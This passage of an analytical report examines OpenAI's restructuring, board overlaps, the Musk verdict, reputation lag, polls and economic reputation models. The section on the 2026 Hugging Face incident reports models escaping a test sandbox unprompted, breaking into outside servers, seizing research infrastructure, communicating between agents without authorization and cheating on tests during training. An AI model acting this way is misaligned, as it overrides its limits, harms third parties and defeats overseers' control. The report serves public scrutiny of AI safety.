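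These figures only illustrate the exchange, because OpenAI has not disclosed the total of the old caps. The Foundation gained a much larger share of the proceeds from ordinary success and gave up most of the proceeds from extraordinary success, the case OpenAI had designed the cap for.

The new stake also changed the Foundation's incentives. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could reward speed when the public needed caution. The 26 percent stake could have a similar effect, since the Foundation now gains from every rise in the share price. OpenAI sees this as an advantage that aligns incentives "around impact and growth". A higher share price does help the Foundation pay for medical research, but it could create a conflict of interest if the charity has to stop the company from releasing its most valuable product.

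### How the mission statement changed

Willison's comparison of the nonprofit's tax returns for 2016 through 2024 shows that the wording about safety became stronger before it disappeared.

| Return for | Goal | Safety | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
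| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Unchanged |
| 2022 and 2023 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The word "safely" appeared in only two tax returns, though "safe AI technology" had been there from the start. The 2021 change was arguably as important as the loss of "safely", because OpenAI stopped writing about helping the world build safe AI and said it would build AI itself. The line about financial return stayed until 2023, four years after OpenAI had created a company to make money for investors. By then the line described the charity but not the business that did most of the work, so removing it made the tax return more accurate.

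The *OpenAI Report Card* describes the loss of "safely" from the 2024 tax return as removing safety from the mission. That is a fair description of the return, which carries some legal weight, but it is misleading about the charity's legal purpose, which appears in its certificate of incorporation. Opponents of the restructuring had already quoted that purpose in their April 2025 letter as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The short sentence in the 2024 return matches it, and the OpenAI Foundation uses the same sentence on its website.

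The 2015 certificate mentioned open-source release, but Altman said OpenAI publicly amended it in 2022 to remove that aim, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the Musk trial. The memorandum protects the mission as it stood in the certificate in October 2025, so it does not restore the open-source aim.

Delaware's attorney general describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, and she could argue in court that safety is part of the purpose. Directors must also ignore profit in safety decisions, a rule that gives safety more legal weight than a word in a tax return did. Dropping "safely" is therefore modest evidence about how OpenAI wanted to describe itself, and much weaker evidence that its legal duties changed.

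### The Charter and the 2026 principles

In April 2026 Altman published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website, but Altman did not mention it in the post or explain whether the principles were meant to replace it.

| Subject | Charter (2018) | Principles (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few"; make key decisions democratically |
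| OpenAI's duty | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | Ensure that AGI benefits everyone; no mention of a fiduciary duty |
| Other developers | Stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and help it | Expect periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further |
| Commercial work | Expect to need "substantial resources" | Build useful products and huge amounts of AI infrastructure |
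| Changing course | Work out the pledge's details case by case | Be open about when, how and why the principles change |

The largest change is that the pledge to stop competing is missing. Altman did write that OpenAI expected to need help from governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the Charter's pledge in one respect, because it could apply when OpenAI is ahead. But he gave no condition that would trigger a pause, and OpenAI would give up much less by collaborating with a competitor than by ceasing to compete.

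The newer language on concentrated power is more ambitious. Altman wrote that AI companies should not make the key decisions alone. He did not name any decision that OpenAI would hand over, so readers cannot yet check whether the company follows this principle.

He also promised to be open about changes to OpenAI's principles. The post itself fell short of that, since it introduced a new set without mentioning that it left out a pledge from the old one. OpenAI could answer that it had not abandoned the Charter, which anyone can still read.

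The difference matters because the two texts have different legal standing. The 2026 principles are a signed post on the company's website and are not legally binding. The Charter is not a contract with the public either, but OpenAI agreed in the memorandum to publish it, and agreed that it describes the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". If the Charter and the principles conflict, the attorneys general have good reason to hold OpenAI to the Charter.

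Their case would be complicated. Not For Private Gain, which welcomed the concession, acknowledged that the pledge to stop competing would legally bind the company only if OpenAI put it in the certificate of incorporation, which it has not done. The memorandum also does not list edits to the Charter among the changes that require 21 days' notice. OpenAI would break the agreement if it quietly deleted the Charter page, but it is unclear what would happen if it rewrote a sentence on that page.

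### What the Musk verdict decided

Musk lost his lawsuit on May 18, 2026, because he had sued too late. He had accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. The nine jurors heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for less than two hours. Their advisory verdict was unanimous, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed for the same reason.

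The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because it stopped after the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to sue over the alleged breach of trust. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI replied that the time limit had run out long before, because he stopped donating directly in 2017 and the company announced its for-profit arm in 2019.

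Both sides claimed more than the verdict established. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, told reporters that the verdict showed Musk's accounts were "stories, not facts" and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when, but no court has found that they did.

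The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. There appears to have been no ruling on an appeal by early December 2026. The appeal would be hard to win because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact for the jury, and Gonzalez Rogers said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported its answer. Even if Musk won on timing, that would probably only reopen the argument about the mission. Meanwhile, the attorneys general can still enforce their own agreements with OpenAI.

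### Who sits on both boards

The attorneys general separated the Foundation's duties from the company's, but they let the same people perform both. Of the ten Foundation directors in August 2026, all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who know the business are harder to mislead, and the board that dismissed Altman in 2023 had complained that it was not properly informed.

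The Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, which is a strong check if the two boards are independent. The overlap makes it much weaker, because nine people sit on both boards and would have to dismiss themselves. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, partly from the company's own chief compliance officer, but training can do little to help a director judge a product in one role after approving it in the other.

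Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on September 9, 2026. He does not serve on the company's board, so his appointment brought the number of Foundation-only directors to two out of eleven. The *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment a last-minute step and the bare minimum the memorandum required. "Last-minute" is harsh, since he joined about seven weeks before the deadline, but the appointment did meet only the minimum requirement.

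The memorandum's wording suggested a somewhat larger change. It required "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to that role. OpenAI instead appointed a new director, Christiano, so nine people still sat on both boards. Delaware required only that two directors stay off the company's board, and the critics accept that Christiano's appointment met this condition. He also brings AI safety expertise that a reassigned director might have lacked.

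Several directors have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten who served before Christiano:

- Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
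- David Vélez and Robin Vince run Nubank and BNY, two financial companies that buy OpenAI's services.

Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank's chief executive gains little personally if OpenAI releases a model early. Altman's ties are more serious because his stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion, including about $1.7 billion in Helion, according to evidence from the Musk trial. The *OpenAI Report Card* also points to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held personal stakes. OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the memorandum.

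The critics describe these deals as "a pattern of self-dealing". The stakes show a conflict of interest, but not that anyone overpaid or that a director with a stake in the deal made the decision. OpenAI counts every director except Altman as independent. Under the memorandum, the board decides whether an outside interest could compromise a director's judgment, so directors with outside interests help decide who is independent.

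### A charity worth $167 billion

The restructuring made the Foundation extremely rich. In December 2026, The New York Times reported from a new tax filing that the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than those of any other American charity. It had begun that year with about $14 million on hand. The total included $140.2 billion in OpenAI stock and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The $26.8 billion is apparently the value of the warrant, a figure OpenAI had not disclosed when it announced the deal.

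Almost all this wealth is stock in one company, so the Foundation can spend only what it raises by selling shares or borrowing against them, or what the company gives it. The Foundation's stake has probably shrunk, too. Not For Private Gain estimated that OpenAI's $122 billion fundraising in March 2026 could have reduced the stake from 26 to 22.3 percent, while raising its value to about $190 billion.

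The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, a tiny amount next to its assets, though it had held the new stake for only two months by the end of the year. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it is not bound by the American requirement that private foundations spend about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here.

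The Foundation's money could do a great deal of good, and the nonprofit had far less in 2024. But funding charitable work is different from controlling an AI company. If the Foundation failed to stop a dangerous release, it would have failed at the task for which OpenAI's founders gave a nonprofit control, even if its money had cured a disease.

### Did the public lose?

Critics of the deal disagree about it. Some told CalMatters that it was full of holes (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had campaigned against the restructuring but thought the attorneys general had won real concessions. A statement he co-wrote in November 2025 called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan. He and his colleagues also thought oversight might increase in practice, because the attorneys general now had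 specific terms to enforce and regular meetings where they could ask about them.

By September 2026 Whitmer and his co-authors were calling the restructuring "a major loss for the public". This was consistent with their earlier position, because they were now comparing the result with the 2019 structure instead of the December 2024 plan. They had also seen the first year under the new structure, including the attack on Hugging Face. It was unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee had known about the earlier warning signs.

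The *OpenAI Report Card* was harsher about the company's conduct. It concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements" for control by the nonprofit but not the intent. This is a reasonable reading of the board appointments, but it is less fair to the committee, which had delayed at least two models.

OpenAI argues that it needed a normal structure to raise capital and to attract and retain talent, and that it has kept "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". The claim about capital is convincing, given that OpenAI raised $122 billion five months later. The claim about governance compares OpenAI with its competitors, so it could be true even though OpenAI's nonprofit is weaker than it was. The old structure also had failings, as the events of November 2023 showed. If the committee uses its power to halt releases, that may protect the public better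 than a broader power that the board cannot exercise.

On balance, the restructuring left the public with less legal protection than it had in 2019, but much more than OpenAI first proposed. How well that protection works will become clearer after OpenAI sells shares to the public, which its finance chief told employees in August 2026 would happen by 2027. The 2019 investors agreed in advance that the mission came before their returns. People who buy shares on a stock exchange will not have agreed to that, so the Foundation's directors will have to be willing to disappoint them to protect the mission.

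## How long did OpenAI's reputation trail its conduct?

The time between OpenAI's actions and officials' responses gives a rough measure of reputation lag, though the result depends heavily on which dates one chooses. OpenAI announced a for-profit company in March 2019, and more than five years passed before a group of senators publicly asked whether it was keeping its safety promises. By contrast, Delaware's attorney general began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024, before the company had published a plan for it.

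### Who noticed, and when

The table lists six events and, for each one, the earliest prominent public sign that each audience had noticed it. Insiders include former employees. The gaps between events and signs are approximate because people often notice a change long before they mention it in public, and one person's complaint does not mean that most of the group agrees.

| Event | Date | Insiders | Press | Officials |
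|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces a for-profit company | March 2019 | December 2020, Amodei's group leaves (21 months) | February 2020, Hao's profile (11 months) | July 2024, senators' letter (5 years 4 months) |
| Microsoft gains the right to block a merger | July 2019 | 2026, Amodei's old notes come out (over 6 years) | 2026, reports on the notes and court exhibits (over 6 years) | None known |
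| The Superalignment team gets less compute than promised | Between July and November 2023 | May 2024, Leike (6 to 10 months) | May 2024, Kahn's report (6 to 10 months) | July 2024, senators' letter (8 to 12 months) |
| OpenAI proposes to end the nonprofit's control | December 2024 | April 2025, former employees' court brief (under 4 months) | At once | October 2024, Delaware's review (before the plan) |
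| OpenAI gives a new account of GPT-2 | March 2025 | March 2025, Brundage (days) | March 2025, Fortune (days) | None known |
| OpenAI's models get around controls in testing | Late May 2026 | July 2026, OpenAI's own disclosure (8 weeks) | July 2026 (8 weeks) | August 2026, letter from 15 states (10 weeks) |

Officials reacted faster to later events, when they reacted at all. They may have been watching OpenAI more closely, but the events also differed in how easily outsiders could learn of them. A computer break-in has a victim who can report it, and Hugging Face reported the 2026 intrusion five days before OpenAI disclosed its involvement. Microsoft's right to block a merger was in a private agreement that outsiders couldn't read.

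The shortest gap among insiders was in a dispute over why OpenAI had withheld GPT-2. Brundage contradicted the company's new explanation almost immediately, and Fortune (2025) reported his complaint within days. The documents that supported him had been public since 2019.

The table probably understates the lag, because it cannot include changes that nobody has noticed yet. It also includes only events that drew criticism, so it cannot show how quickly people notice when OpenAI does something well.

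### One gap, five starting dates

OpenAI announced the for-profit company on March 11, 2019, and reporters covered it immediately. MIT Technology Review published Hao's profile 11 months later, because it took that long for a journalist to interview enough people to judge whether OpenAI still behaved as it claimed to. The senators' letter came five years and four months after the announcement.

Both figures change if the count starts from a different event.

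| Starting event | Date | Gap to Hao's profile | Gap to the senators' letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders doubt that a nonprofit can raise enough money | July 2017 | 2 years 7 months | 7 years |
| OpenAI forms the for-profit partnership | September 2018 | 1 year 5 months | 5 years 10 months |
| OpenAI announces it | March 2019 | 11 months | 5 years 4 months |
| Microsoft agrees to invest | July 2019 | 7 months | 5 years |
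| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | The profile came first | 1 year 8 months |

July 2017 is the right starting date for measuring how long donors' picture of OpenAI was out of date. March 2019 is fairer to officials, who could not have known about the founders' private doubts. Someone who thinks officials had little reason to worry until OpenAI had a mass-market product would start with ChatGPT's release and find them only moderately slow.

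The length of the gap also depends on the end date chosen. If the FTC's investigation of July 2023 counts as the first official sign, the gap from March 2019 is a year shorter.

None of the five starting dates marks a moment when OpenAI became careless. It announced the for-profit company during its cautious release of GPT-2. For much of the five years, there may have been little misconduct for officials to find. The best-documented case of OpenAI falling short of a safety promise concerns the Superalignment team's compute, and officials took at most a year to ask about it.

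### Polls on trust in OpenAI

Polls could measure the public's lag more directly, but the main ones began too late. The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of America's most visible companies, first included OpenAI in 2024. In Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024), OpenAI ranked 68th with a score of 71.8, while Microsoft ranked 18th with 77.5. Harris interviewed people between March 6 and 18 that year (Axios, 2024), after the board crisis but before Leike resigned and the exit agreements became public. Without an earlier score, we can't tell from this poll whether the crisis had hurt OpenAI's reputation.

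Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI ranked 68th again in 2026. Between the two surveys, the company disbanded the Superalignment team, apologized for the exit agreements and removed the limit on investors' profits.

The unchanged rank does not prove that the public failed to notice. Harris draws up a new list of companies for each ranking, so a company's position depends partly on the others. Harris also revised its scoring in 2026, dropping attributes such as values and good causes and adding "relevance". Axios (2026) reported that this moved the average company's score by only 0.1 points. More importantly, the score combines trust and character with other attributes, such as where the business is heading. Someone could think OpenAI had become less careful and still rate it well because ChatGPT was useful.

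OpenAI's rank held steady, but its ratings split by party. Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia and Meta, so the change probably had little to do with OpenAI's safety record.

The polling firm Morning Consult asks people whether they trust a brand to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) found that in March and April 2026, 32 percent of Americans trusted OpenAI a lot or some, 23 percent trusted it not much or not at all, and 44 percent had no opinion. OpenAI's net score (the share who trust it minus the share who do not) fell by 2.2 points in the year to April 2026. Net scores fell for seven of the ten AI brands compared, but rose by 1.4 points for Anthropic and 6 points for Google's Gemini.

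Americans gave ChatGPT a net score of 18, about twice the score they gave OpenAI. ChatGPT's score fell slightly in the United States over the year but rose by 9.9 points in India and 8.2 in Brazil. Most respondents had probably never heard of the Charter or the Superalignment team. Even in the United States, only 20 percent agreed that AI companies' products might end human civilization, about half the share who said people had used the products to spread misinformation. A general question about trust will therefore mostly measure concerns other than those OpenAI's safety staff resigned over.

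The Harris and Morning Consult surveys both took place before the Hugging Face incident. In August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, CNBC published a poll in which 69 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Altman to act responsibly on AI (Wilkins, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, 2026). The figures for Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were nearly the same. More than three in four distrusted Dario Amodei (The News International, *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds*, 2026). Anthropic has a stronger reputation for caution than OpenAI and ranked 15th in the Harris poll, so these young people were probably judging technology executives in general.

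Expert grades would be more useful if the criteria stayed the same from year to year. Stanford researchers have scored AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency since 2023, but in 2025 they replaced some indicators and made others stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). A company's score could therefore fall without any change in its behavior. The index also covers only transparency, which is one part of safety.

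### Counting the word "safety"

No published study seems to have tracked how news coverage of OpenAI's safety changed over the decade. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied OpenAI's own language instead. They collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025 and counted how often it used certain groups of words each year, such as "safe", "safety" and "safely", which they treated as one term.

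OpenAI's mentions of safety peaked at 687 in 2024, when it also mentioned risk 386 times. It never used "ethics" or related words more than seven times in a year, and only 16 of the 424 articles contained any of them. The article that used them most was about a new compliance officer whose previous job title, at Uber, included the word "ethics".

In 2024 OpenAI also disbanded two safety teams and lost many of its safety specialists, but a reader who judged the company only by its language would have thought it cared about safety at least as much as ever.

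Talk of safety is a poor measure of safety because it takes little effort and can increase for opposite reasons. A company may write more about safety because it is doing more safety work or because critics are forcing it to respond. An apology for a safety failure and an announcement of a new test both add to the count. Some of the increase also came from the name of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which was formed in May 2024. Wilfley and colleagues found that "safety security committee" had become a common phrase by 2023 and 2024.

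The 687 mentions are also a raw count, so they depend on how much OpenAI published. If it had posted 30 articles with 150 mentions of safety in one year and 150 articles with 687 mentions in another, the total would have more than quadrupled while the average article mentioned safety slightly less often. The collection ends in July 2025, so the full-year total for 2025 could exceed 2024's.

The study includes no comparison with other AI companies, and it covers only texts that OpenAI chose to publish and keep online. OpenAI sometimes changes those pages. For example, it first labeled one 2023 post "Safety & Alignment" and later changed the label to "Safety".

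Wilfley and colleagues conclude that there was significant "ethics washing", which means using ethical language to gain a good reputation without accepting real limits. Their counts support only the narrower claim that OpenAI preferred to write about safety and risk rather than ethics. To show ethics washing, they would have to compare what OpenAI wrote with what it did, which they recommend for future research. The study also cannot measure reputation lag, because it contains no evidence about what outsiders believed.

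### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including an internal model it did not plan to release. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. No one had told them to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and made some private test material public. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

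OpenAI had missed an earlier warning in late May, when one of its teams saw a model get internet access it was not supposed to have. When a related security problem came up on July 5, the leaders who handled it did not grasp how much the models were communicating with one another, and the company resumed testing a few days later. It detected the wider activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and made it public on July 21. The gap between conduct and disclosure is about eight weeks counting from the first sign in May, or about ten days counting from the break-in.

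OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once its leaders understood what had happened, but many people distrusted the disclosure. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Researchers had made a similar complaint about GPT-2 seven years earlier, when OpenAI's warnings about the model also advertised its power, but the 2026 incident had a real victim.

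Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies demanded more details within days, and that Brockman avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million in computing resources for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

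OpenAI published a full technical report on August 26, five weeks after the disclosure. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, published their own investigation the same day. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the internal model, delayed some training and tightened its controls on internet access.

### From a preservation letter to a lawsuit

By August 4, two weeks after the disclosure, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Their reaction was fast but not entirely accurate. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but the model mainly responsible for the break-in was for internal use only.

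California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14 about their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC's demand is weaker evidence about OpenAI's standing than California's investigation, because Anthropic received one too.

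California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Bonta alleged in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company had "misled and endangered the public" by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state calls OpenAI a public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). If California can prove the claims were deceptive, statements that once helped OpenAI's reputation will become evidence against it.

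The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each case was. California says OpenAI would not give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages.

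OpenAI told CNBC that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta himself took about a year to change his position. In October 2025 he accepted OpenAI's restructuring based on the company's own documents. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The November lawsuit is about the security incidents and does not reopen the deal, but it shows that his office is much less willing to trust what OpenAI says.

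OpenAI has therefore largely lost its special standing with officials, at least in the states. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and Altman in June, before the break-in, over alleged harm to consumers. Attorneys general are now asking the company for evidence, when they might once have asked for its advice about AI. It is much harder to say that OpenAI has lost its standing with the public, because the polls do not show that most people ever thought it was unusually safe.

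### Evidence that OpenAI has improved

Altman told Fortune in September that the break-in was OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. He said the company should not train or release a model unless it could make a credible safety case, an evidence-based argument that people can monitor and control the system. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. The pause is better evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety than the interview, because losing training time sets a company back in a close race.

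OpenAI disclosed several other safety incidents in September and set up a process for reporting future ones. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the company was still disclosing more activity by rogue agents when California issued its subpoena. Outlook Business reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common safety standards and closer cooperation between governments and AI companies.

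OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to ask for stronger state safety rules, including independent audits and controls for shutting systems down. In 2022 it had argued in Brussels for lighter treatment of GPT-3. The *OpenAI Report Card* replies that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary. That objection is fair, though asking for binding rules is one way a company could answer it.

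In August OpenAI had also published embarrassing findings about how it trained the internal model behind the break-in. It traced the break-in largely to models trying to cheat on a test. Reviewing its records, it found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to that model, and that the training had then reinforced the behavior. Unauthorized communication between agents had also increased during training.

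OpenAI could have left this out to protect its image, since it suggests that the company's own training helped cause the break-in. Publishing the findings is good evidence of candor, even though OpenAI may have expected them to come out anyway. By then, 15 states had told it to keep its records, and METR and Redwood Research were about to publish their own report. The findings are still bad news, because the models' behavior got worse during training and OpenAI identified the trend in hindsight.

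OpenAI said it was responding with stricter requirements on alignment (whether a model acts as people intend) at every stage of a model's life, and was using significantly more computing power to monitor models' written reasoning. These measures fit the problem, since the break-in mainly involved an internal model running with fewer safeguards. But OpenAI had also promised computing power for safety in 2023, and the Superalignment team reportedly got far less than its promised share.

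California's complaint depends heavily on how OpenAI treats models before release. The state alleges that OpenAI protects its public models but removes those protections during training and experiments. If so, customers could find OpenAI's products well behaved even while the company ran its laboratory carelessly.

### Can a bad reputation outlast bad conduct?

A company that starts looking harder for problems will usually find more of them, and its reputation may suffer as a result. Suppose two companies each lose control of an agent 80 times a year. One detects and reports all 80 cases, while the other has weak monitoring and reports five. The first company is safer to deal with, but it will get worse headlines and probably more subpoenas. OpenAI's disclosures since July may have hurt its reputation somewhat in this way.

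Lawsuits also keep old conduct in the news. California's case mainly concerns events before August 2026, and a trial could bring them up again years from now, whatever OpenAI does in the meantime. Distrust can also affect how people interpret new evidence, because someone who already thinks OpenAI is insincere can dismiss a disclosure as publicity and see silence as a cover-up.

But not all of OpenAI's bad reputation is out of date. California's complaint about withheld information concerns OpenAI's conduct in the fall of 2026, after it had promised more openness. The company's best evidence of improvement is also recent. If OpenAI did become more careful in August 2026, it had been so for only about four months by early December. Hao's profile appeared 11 months after OpenAI announced its for-profit company. By that standard, an equally thorough account of any improvement would not be late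 if it appeared in the summer of 2027.

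## Why does reputation change more slowly than conduct?

A company's reputation can be years out of date even when the people judging it are reasonable. Economists have built mathematical models of reputation since the early 1980s, mostly about shops, manufacturers and monopolies. None of the models below concerns AI, but the problem is similar. Outsiders cannot see directly how careful a company is, so they must infer it from the events they hear about.

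### Why companies pay for a reputation

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from a puzzle about a chain store with a monopoly in a series of markets. In each market, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can tolerate it or start a price war that hurts them both. The game theorist Reinhard Selten had shown that fighting early rivals will not scare off later ones if everyone knows what the chain gains and loses, although common sense suggests that it would. In the last market, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will not fight. Everyone can predict this, so fighting in the market before it deters nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market.

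In Kreps and Wilson's version, rivals think there is a small chance that the chain prefers fighting to giving in. Even a chain that doesn't prefer fighting will then fight early rivals, because giving in once would reveal its preference to everyone. In one example, a rival would gain as much if the chain gave in as it would lose in a price war, and it sees a 1 in 10 chance that the chain prefers to fight. No rival then enters until only three markets are left, however many there were at the start.

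Kreps and Wilson thought the same reasoning applied to a company's reputation for good products. For an AI company, the equivalent of a price war is an expensive act of caution, such as delaying a release. A company that cares only about money may still delay releases if outsiders think it might care about safety and it will need their trust many more times. While it does so, outsiders can't tell it apart from a sincere company. The incentive to delay weakens as the company nears the last time it will need their trust. On this reasoning, a company that expected to build AGI soon, and to need nobody's trust afterward, would have less reason to protect its reputation.

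Kreps and Wilson's model depends on two strong assumptions: every rival observes all the chain's earlier moves, and a single failure to fight ruins the chain's reputation for good. They admitted that they had made reputation "easily shattered", and suspected that this was part of what made it so powerful. Under these assumptions, a company's reputation would collapse the first time it visibly gave in, so there would be almost no lag between conduct and reputation. A model can explain a long lag only if outsiders can miss or misread what the company does.

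### When outsiders see only part of what happens

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, modeled a company whose customers see only noisy signals of its conduct, so a bad outcome might reflect carelessness or bad luck. The company is either committed to good conduct or does whatever is most profitable, and its type is fixed at the start.

In an example from Cripps and colleagues, the company earns 2 in each period if it behaves well and customers trust it, 3 if it cuts corners while they still trust it, and 1 if it cuts corners after they have stopped. Cutting corners always earns more in the short run, so the only reason not to do it is the trust the company would lose later. Cripps and colleagues proved that customers eventually recognize an ordinary company for what it is, so it cannot keep up the appearance of commitment forever.

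Once customers are nearly certain that a company is good, one more bad signal hardly changes their minds, so cutting a single corner does almost no harm to the company's reputation. The company therefore cuts corners now and then, and eventually there are too many bad signals to be bad luck.

The proof assumes that no single signal is conclusive but that a long run of signals shows how the company behaves. It also assumes that an ordinary company would not choose good conduct if it ignored the future, and that customers have one clearly best response to good conduct. The result would not apply if safety were always in the company's immediate interest.

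Cripps and colleagues proved that the company is eventually exposed, but not how soon. Because its reputation responds only weakly to its conduct, the company is tempted to cut corners and also takes longer to be exposed. Their result therefore offers little reassurance to an official who has to decide this year whether to trust a laboratory.

### Quality that outlasts effort

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013) modeled another source of delay in *Reputation for Quality*. In their model, a product's quality depends on the company's past investment. Quality stays the same until a random shock makes the product obsolete, and the company's investment at that moment determines the new quality. Customers see neither the investment nor the quality directly, and the company's reputation is their belief that its quality is high.

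Suppose a shock comes once every three years on average. A company with a good product that stopped investing today would have a 72 percent chance of avoiding a shock for a year and a 37 percent chance of avoiding one for three years. Until a shock came, even a perfectly informed customer would find nothing wrong with the product. A laboratory that cut its safety research could similarly benefit for years from the tests and tools its former staff had built.

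In this model, a company's effort depends on how customers learn. In a 2010 version of the paper, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn showed that if no single event is conclusive, beliefs change slowly when customers are already nearly certain. With a steady flow of noisy information, the change in belief is proportional to the probability that quality is high multiplied by the probability that it is low. That product is 0.25 for an undecided customer and about 0.01 for one who is 99 percent sure, so the same news changes the confident customer's belief only about one twenty-fifth as much. If investment is cheap enough, the model has an equilibrium in which companies invest when their reputation is below some level and stop when it is above. In one numerical example, that level is 90 percent.

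The opposite happens if one disaster can prove that a product is bad. A company with an excellent reputation then has the most to lose and keeps investing, while a company that has lost its reputation may give up because customers no longer expect it to improve. Officials therefore have a reason not to treat their current distrust of OpenAI as permanent, since a company that cannot regain trust has less to gain by becoming careful.

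### Four lapses in six years

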